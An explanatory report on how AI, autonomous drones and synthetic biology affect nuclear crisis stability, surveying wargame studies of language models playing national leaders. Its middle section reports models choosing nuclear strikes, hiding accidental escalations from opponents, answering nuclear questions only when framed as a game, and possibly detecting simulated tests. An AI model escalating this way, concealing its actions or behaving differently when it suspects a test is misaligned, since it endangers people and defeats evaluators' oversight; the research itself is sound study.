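| Average answer among MPs | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
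|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental Russian launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the one that left the decision to Putin, but they were still about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarizes the results more simply, saying that automation made threats more credible and people more willing to back down. The claim about credibility holds for the public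 but not for the MPs, whose views matter more in a crisis.

The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the strategy, which is proving that the system is on when a government could secretly keep an override. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was on.

The machine would also endanger its owner as much as everyone else. Suppose it checks for a NATO attack once an hour and has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each time. Over 30 days, it would have a 51 percent chance of launching by mistake. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of that would still leave a 7 percent chance. A leader who only wanted to frighten NATO would be taking an enormous risk, but one who was desperate or overconfident might try it.

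### What human control requires

American law and practice already leave the final decision to a person. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But a president who sees one AI-generated picture of the situation, a short list of options and a countdown is unlikely to discover if the picture is wrong. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if states turn the principle into operational safeguards.

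The person deciding how to respond to a warning needs some evidence that has not passed through the same software as the rest. At least one sensor should have its own processing and its own analysts, even if combining everything would be more efficient. Officers also need to see when sensors disagree and how often similar alarms have been false. A display that shows only "97 percent confidence" leaves out both, and the figure may mean only that the new data resemble the training data.

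Leaders must be able to wait before deciding whether to launch. A leader who believes that the country's missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes is under pressure to accept the machine's assessment, however well the display presents it. Submarines and reliable communications may therefore do more for human control than another approval step. The system should also default to not launching if nobody answers or the network fails. That default is hard to combine with any version of Perimeter.

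Engineers and commanders far below the president hold much of the control, because engineers set the threshold for an alarm and commanders write the procedures for responding to it. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even a sceptical operator may have to follow the algorithm. Militaries could insert false alarms into exercises to test whether officers catch them, and repeat the tests after every major software update.

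Officers also need to know that they can reject an alarm without ruining their careers. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook properly during the incident.

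## What do language models do when they play leaders in a crisis?

Researchers test AI advice about a rival's intentions in simulated crises because they can't check it against a real nuclear war. They use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words. Each model runs or advises an invented government, and the researchers record its choices.

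### How a simulation works

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy was given a short history of its country and a list of goals, some of which clashed with its neighbours'. Every day it wrote out its private reasoning and picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A second model then summarised the consequences for everyone. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

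Each action earned an escalation score.

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| No change | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

On this scale, a nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, and 30 peaceful gestures would cancel it out. The average score can therefore hide the event that matters most, so it helps to look at the nuclear choices separately.

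Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. From the neutral start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat each, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. For a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, the figure was 7 percent. Its output justified one attack with "We have it! Let's use it." All five models also built up their armed forces, although disarming would have improved other variables in the game, such as political stability.

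### Models beside human experts

The previous study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three language models, which simulated whole teams, play the same game. In it, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an AI-enabled weapon later misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Players chose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear, so the game tests crisis stability only in the wide sense.

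GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. In some ways the models were more restrained than the experts, such as being more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for targeting.

The simulated team members rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to what the team did. So a planner could not have used these models to compare how a cautious cabinet and a reckless one would behave.

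### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in charge of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The countries loosely resembled the superpowers around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads to the other's 347, but a weaker army.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's action, announced an intention and chose its own action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but each option also had a hidden number, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory,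 and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming an action one to three steps more severe.

Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached a threat against cities or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
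| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of the games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, and told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely". But two of the options above 450 are threats that don't involve firing a weapon. Payne mentions three cases where a country made such a threat before any nuclear use. If nobody used a nuclear weapon later in those games, only 81 percent of the games included a nuclear strike.

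Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini launched it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The other two happened when GPT-5.2 chose options 725 and 950 and the accident rule turned those choices into all-out attacks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, fairly objects that Payne obscures this difference by writing that GPT "proved willing" to go that far. Payne does report the accidents elsewhere in the paper.

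Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The model responsible always learned that its move had been unintended, but no model ever told its opponent. Opponents then treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Threats, deadlines and concessions

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the other 73 percent includes cases in which the opponent carried on as before. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, so the figure mostly describes how models respond to a player known for bluffing. Nuclear use was no more effective than threats, with opponents backing down after four of the 28 nuclear moves in one of Payne's counts.

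GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four contests against other models and reached 450 in only 17 percent of its appearances. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six of eight and reached 450 every time. Before one nuclear strike on the last turn, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The threshold model described earlier predicts similar behavior from a state losing a conventional war, because a state with little left to lose needs less reason to strike first.

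But the deadline games had more frightening stories. In one, the players were told that their regime faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers cleaner evidence from 320 simpler games among four models. War broke out in 65 percent of the ordinary games and in every game where the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. When the players could communicate, war broke out in 42.5 percent of games.

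Eight of the 30 options in Payne's games involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened about 7 percent of the time.

Payne suggests that models may learn escalation more easily than capitulation during training, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules don't reward a model for accepting defeat to prevent a nuclear war. Conceding means losing territory, territory decides the winner, and deaths don't affect the result.

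### Have newer tests changed the picture?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise governments in 151 short scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

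The rate below 2 percent is a share of answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, so the two can't be compared directly. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gave the two sides about 31 chances in total to reach 450. If the probability were 2 percent each time, about 47 percent of games would reach that level. Payne's counts imply that the models chose 450 or higher in between 4 and 11 percent of their moves. That is still more often than in the advice test, but the gap is far smaller than the headline figures suggest.

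*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found much higher nuclear launch rates when models made a single decision framed as a move in a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expect it to win, against an opponent that could not retaliate. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 percent of English runs, even when their side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side would otherwise lose, and never in the other two situations.

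GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, as adviser to a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear rival | Reached 450 in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | A fixed last turn and higher stakes | Reached 450 in 100% of appearances |
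| Touchent | One move, no retaliation, instructions to win | Launched in 100% of English runs |

The other studies show no clear trend towards restraint. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models released after Rivera's. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, these models escalated similarly, and better reasoning did not reduce the escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models in a game about Greenland, and all of them escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least and Kimi K2.6 most. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants also chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first.

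### Where does the escalation come from?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, let AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The analysts expected escalation, but the players avoided it, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other causes.

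Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' failure to de-escalate on their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom appear in the texts that models learn from.

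Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models. The models played both sides, and they behaved very differently under the same instructions. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These results are good evidence that the rules alone do not produce escalation, but they don't show how the same models would behave if the rules rewarded avoiding war.

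Small changes to prompts and settings can also change how much models escalate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs when it was already winning. The rate rose to 93 percent when it was told to reason only in English, and was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese instead. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran Rivera's neutral scenario with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut it by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their fix is useful and easy to apply, but if fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a careless or hostile user could presumably raise it just as easily.

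Models may also notice that the crisis is not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models it tested often considered whether the internet services they were using were simulated. Those tests concerned cybersecurity, but the problem also applies to simulated crises. A model may look more dangerous than it is if it launches because it takes the crisis for a game in which nobody can get hurt, or safer than it is if it holds back because it suspects a safety test. In Touchent's study, several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use and took part only when the same decision was a move in a game.

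Some of the models' apparent decisions may be closer to reciting history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

### Using models as advisers

The advice test by Jensen and colleagues is closest to how a government might use these systems, and its most worrying result is that the models gave inconsistent advice. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent. An officer who asked only once would see a single reasoned answer, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency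 does not guarantee restraint.

The models' advice also varies with the country they are advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two tests used different models and questions, so a bias found in one may not appear in another. Jensen and colleagues say some differences may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

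Models that show restraint in a crisis may still decline to cooperate with arms control agreements. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate with these agreements more often than five of the other seven. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 percent of the time. The limited answer choices may exaggerate these rates. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

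A government that wants to use a model for this work should test the exact system it plans to deploy, with its own instructions and documents, and ask each question many times in different words. These tests can show whether the advice is consistent, but not whether it is good. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the advice with, and no human experts answered the same questions.

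These results don't show how likely a real state is to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as studies of human conflict. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may soon make such decisions together, so AI's part is worth studying in its own right. To study it, researchers would need to give officials a model's advice in a simulated nuclear crisis and measure whether it changes their decisions.

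## Do drones and autonomous weapons make escalation easier?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may fire before any officer knows it has found a target, whereas a leader can ignore a language model's advice. Most military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a person steers them by radio or programs them to fly to a fixed point.

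Some arguments about escalation apply to any drone, because no crew is at risk on board. Others apply only when software controls the firing, because the weapons could then react to each other faster than people can intervene. Experiments and wars have produced a fair amount of evidence about how the absence of a crew affects escalation, but very little about the effect of faster reactions.

### Why they might make escalation easier

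A government that sends a drone won't have to explain a dead or captured pilot. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones can make force look less risky to the state using it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies finding that American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

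*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other, would give states a stronger incentive to attack first. Swarms can be cheap and can overwhelm a defence by coming from many directions at once. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones of a type that fighter jets can release in flight. A drone that size could carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, but that might be enough to wreck a nuclear force's antenna or sensor. Altmann and Sauer doubt that an attacker would be confident of a complete disarming strike, but they expect the possibility alone to make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

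Intent is also harder to judge when no person is present. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The other side could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the weapon to fire, because remotely controlled and autonomous weapons can look identical and may differ only in a single software setting.

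The spread of autonomous weapons will also be hard to limit, because software is easy to copy and hackers can steal it. Altmann and Sauer counted ten countries with armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. As more states and armed groups acquire autonomous weapons, more of them will be able to start a crisis that draws in a nuclear-armed ally.

Competition may push even reluctant militaries towards autonomy. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber defence. But he acknowledged that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined this pressure in *When Speed Kills*, a talk at the University of Oxford. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine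 speed can mean losing faster as well as winning faster. A state that fears a very fast conventional defeat might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or give commanders advance authority to fire them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes this as one way conventional AI could threaten nuclear stability.

### Two swarms in a strait

Suppose two rivals, Red and Blue, each keep a swarm of armed drone boats in the same narrow strait during a crisis. Both navies have programmed their boats to prepare when the other side prepares, and to fire only in self-defence.

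| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a wave, and Red's software classifies it as a possible missile launch |
| 0.3 seconds | Red's boats scatter and switch on their targeting radars as a precaution |
| 0.8 seconds | Blue's software detects the radars, and Blue's boats move into firing positions |
| 1.5 seconds | Red's software now has two signs of an attack, which together pass its threshold for self-defence, and Red's boats fire |
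| 4 seconds | Blue's boats fire back and alert every Blue drone in the area |
| 20 seconds | Blue's aerial drones hit the coastal radar that guides Red's boats |
| 60 seconds | The first officers on either side read the alerts |

By the time people get involved, both sides have suffered losses and each has evidence that seems to show the other was at fault. Blue's officers can see that Red's radars came on first, while Red's can see that Blue took up firing positions before anyone fired. Horowitz and colleagues would call Red's first shot accidental escalation, because nobody in Red's government meant to attack. Blue's strike on the radar could be inadvertent escalation, because Blue's commanders had approved strikes of that kind but may not have known that Red also used the radar to warn of nuclear attack.

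The fight grows because each reaction is stronger than the action that triggered it. Two booksellers' pricing programs got into a similar loop on Amazon in 2011, even though each was correctly following a simple rule. One priced an out-of-print biology textbook at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other priced it at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in 52 rounds, and the textbook did reach that price before one of the sellers stepped in.

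The stock-market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, is a better-known comparison. American share prices plunged within minutes as high-speed trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above rival states can impose such a pause. Exchanges also cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. A sell order can affect a whole market almost at once, but drone boats have to travel, can only hit what is in range, and run out of ammunition. The fight in the strait might end within minutes if nobody reinforced it. The nuclear danger would come mainly from what the two governments concluded about each other, and from any damage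 to warning or command systems.

A navy could add its own pause, for example by requiring a person's approval before its drones attack anything on land. That would have saved the coastal radar. But Altmann and Sauer expect militaries to gradually give up such safeguards in pursuit of speed, and note that neither side can test in advance how its software will interact with an enemy's.

No two largely autonomous forces have yet fought each other, so the closest evidence comes from games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory wargame about a conventional conflict in which the players had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is risky because it takes people out of the decision just when someone needs to notice the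 other side's reply. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI. The center's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. This is some evidence against the idea that a rival's AI frightens people into attacking, but it has little bearing on weapons that might fire before people can choose a strategy.

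### Does losing a drone call for revenge?

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

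Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern with 28 people who had military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned the teams to two scenarios that were identical except for the aircraft: four teams lost a Predator drone, and three lost a similar aircraft with its crew of four.

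| What the team did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

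If the type of aircraft lost had made no difference, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crewed aircraft, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, even with so few teams. Most of the teams that lost a drone worried about looking weak, and they proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. But they also joked about the loss, and one player suggested that the United States send Katunia a bill.

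Losing a crewed aircraft in the game also meant losing four lives, so the game alone cannot separate the effect of losing the aircraft from the effect of the deaths. One of the three teams planned its strikes against forces that might hinder recovery of the bodies. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or reached safety. On average, officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

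Restraint after each loss does not necessarily make escalation less likely overall, because states may fly drones more often and rivals may be more willing to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg found this greater willingness in another wargame, and it seems to exist outside games too. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that this would have violated the two countries' agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had been crewed.

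Drones could be lost more often than crewed aircraft, which could offset the lower risk of retaliation for each loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose one crewed aircraft a year to a rival and have a 30 percent chance of responding with military strikes. It switches to drones and flies them three times as often, and the rival becomes twice as willing to shoot, so the state loses six a year. If each loss has a 5 percent chance of leading to strikes, the chance of strikes in a given year is about 26 percent, slightly lower than before. If each loss has a 10 percent chance, the yearly chance is 47 percent. No one has good estimates of these numbers for any real pair of rivals. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) still describes it as unclear how uncrewed weapons affect leaders' readiness to use force.

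The finding also covers only the loss of a drone, not the damage a drone does. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran answered by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops.

### Other reasons they might calm a crisis

Surveillance drones can reveal an enemy's preparations in time for the other side to respond, which makes a surprise attack less attractive. A government can also send a drone into a disputed area as a signal, accept its loss, or withdraw it without seeming to abandon anyone. But a drone can be a weak signal because the government risks little by sending it. RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment.

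Since a machine has no life to protect, its owner can program it to hold fire for longer than a frightened sailor would. In the strait, Red could have programmed its boats not to shoot until something hit them. It might have lost a boat or two in a real attack, but the flash of sunlight would not have made them fire. Drones can also help a defender on land. In Ukraine, neither army can easily gather tanks and troops near the front without drones finding and attacking them, which makes it harder to seize territory quickly.

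Horowitz doubts that militaries will hand over control as readily as the pessimists fear. Armed forces want weapons that work, leaders want to keep their options open, and nuclear planners already allow for fast conventional defeats. But he acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. His argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, where a malfunction could be catastrophic. It is weaker for cheap drones, because losing a few to software errors costs little and jamming gives armies a strong reason to make them rely less on a radio link.

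Horowitz and colleagues calculate that an uncrewed, nuclear-armed bomber could stay in the air for days with refuelling, while the longest missions by crewed B-2 bombers have lasted about 40 hours. More time in the air would make the force harder to destroy on the ground, but control over a nuclear weapon on patrol would depend on a radio link and onboard software. A drone could also fall into an adversary's hands, as happened in 2011 when an American stealth drone came down in Iran, which kept it. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, raises a different problem because it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York. The two sides could agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way.

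### What recent wars show

India and Pakistan fought the first large drone exchange between nuclear-armed states in May 2025, but drones did not start the fighting. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps on May 7, and Pakistan shot down Indian fighter jets. Over the next two days, both sides relied heavily on drones. India attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harop drones, which can home in on radar signals on their own or follow an operator's commands. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. On May 10, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and a ceasefire followed the same day.

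In the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, drones may have let both governments retaliate without risking more pilots, giving diplomats more time. They may also have made it easier to spread the fighting from the border to air defences and cities, and so made the later missile attacks more likely. The order of events fits either explanation. In the 2019 crisis, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot and released him two days later, which helped both sides to stop, and a captured drone offers no similar chance to de-escalate. But India also hit more targets in 2025 than in 2019, and American pressure for a ceasefire may have mattered more than any weapon, so comparing the two crises cannot show how much difference the drones made.

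On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and damaged about ten of those beyond repair. The aircraft hit included long-range bombers that could carry nuclear weapons but had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine. People chose the targets, and autonomy helped some of the drones reach them. According to Ukraine, each drone had its own operator, and software flew it along a planned route if the signal failed.

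Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on critical sites that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. But it responded to the raid with conventional weapons, firing more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine on the night of June 5. This may not have been much of an escalation, because Russia had launched 472 drones the night before the raid.

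The raid closely resembled the kind of attack on nuclear forces that Altmann and Sauer had described in 2017, except that people controlled the drones. It is good evidence that small drones can reach such forces, but much weaker evidence that nuclear-armed rivals could attack each other this way without nuclear escalation, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia still had its missiles and submarines.

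In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO pilots shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia said it had not planned to attack targets there. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations and did not strike back. Doubt about Russia's intentions may have helped Poland hold back, though Poland also had good reasons to avoid a war with Russia whatever had crossed its border. Without drones, however, the incident might not have happened, because Russia would probably not have sent 20 crewed aircraft.

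In February 2026, an American fighter pilot shot down an Iranian drone approaching the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. American commanders said the drone's intent was unclear, and nothing made public suggests it was operating autonomously. Iran did not retaliate, and the two governments held talks in Oman within days. Iran's restraint fits Lin-Greenberg's experimental findings, but Iran also had reason to avoid a fight with a carrier group and to keep the talks alive. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Larger disputes, including the one over Iran's nuclear programme, explain that decision better than the lost drone does.

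## What could synthetic biology do to arms races and crises?

After an outbreak of disease, investigators may not know at first whether it was an attack, whereas they can examine a drone's wreckage to find out who sent it. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, could make such doubts more dangerous. It widens the range of weapons that a government might suspect a rival of developing, and most of the work looks like ordinary medical research. The IFSH experts expected it to have little effect on crises. That seems right if the worry is a disarming strike, but a suspected attack could still push leaders into a war.

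### How biological weapons differ from nuclear ones

Under ideal conditions for the attacker, a biological weapon could kill as many people as a nuclear explosion, but *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) argues that the two weapons affect stability very differently.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | Immediate and fairly predictable | Delayed, variable and hard to predict |
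| Danger to the user | Mainly retaliation and fallout | The disease may also infect the user's own troops or population |
| Identifying the attacker | Sensors can track most missiles and aircraft | The outbreak may look natural, and there may be no launch to track |
| Facilities | Large, costly and specialised | Small, and similar to those used for medicine |
| Defence | Little protection against a large attack | Vaccines, drugs, air filters and quarantine can all help |
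| Defensive research | Usually easy to tell from building a bomb | Often needs the same germs, skills and equipment as a weapon |

Disease is badly suited to a disarming strike because people fall ill at different times, so some crews could still launch. In March 2020 COVID-19 spread through the American aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt, infecting more than a quarter of its crew of about 4,800 and putting it out of action for about two months. But nobody could have timed such an outbreak precisely, and American commanders reported no effect on their nuclear mission. Submarine crews already on patrol are also about as isolated from an epidemic as anyone can be.

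Koblentz thinks biological weapons appeal mostly to states and terrorists that want to overturn the existing order, because the weapons rely on surprise and leave property intact. Few states or terrorists have used them. *What rough beast* (2009) finds no verified use by any state since the Second World War, although the United States and the Soviet Union both built stockpiles. Koblentz, however, counts South Africa's use of biological agents for sabotage, so the record depends partly on what counts as warfare.

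### How defensive research can start an arms race

A state that wants a vaccine against a germ has to study that germ, and it may also want to know how an enemy would use it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it allows such research for protective and other peaceful purposes. It does not define those purposes, and it has no system for verifying that members comply.

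In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant able to produce biological agents, tested Soviet-designed bomblets, and pursued a genetically engineered strain of anthrax. The agencies said all of this was defensive and legal. But Koblentz reports that they had not told the National Security Council about some of it, or included it in the yearly declarations that Convention members make to reassure each other. American officials would probably have called the same three projects a weapons programme if they had found them in Russia.

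With so little to go on, governments have made large errors in both directions.

| Suspected programme | What others believed | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Second World War | The Allies feared a serious threat | Hitler had forbidden biological weapons, and Germany did very little offensive research |
| Japan, Second World War | The US military thought the programme was small | The programme was far larger |
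| Iraq, 1991 | American intelligence missed the main production plant | Iraq had weapons ready to use |
| Iraq, 2003 | American intelligence believed the programme was larger than in 1991 | Inspectors found no stockpiles and no active programme |

The German case shows how worst-case planning can start an arms race even when only one side is competing. The Allies feared Hitler's programme, so they rushed into their own biological weapons work, both defensive and offensive.

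Suspicion doesn't always have this effect. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, although a government review the next year found that the United States had no "useful intelligence" on Soviet production and stockpiling. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and officials worried that developing cheap weapons of mass killing would encourage weaker states to build their own. In Richardson's terms, a secure nuclear force had brought the American reaction coefficient for biological weapons close to zero.

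### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans were only hiding their work better.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but outside scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

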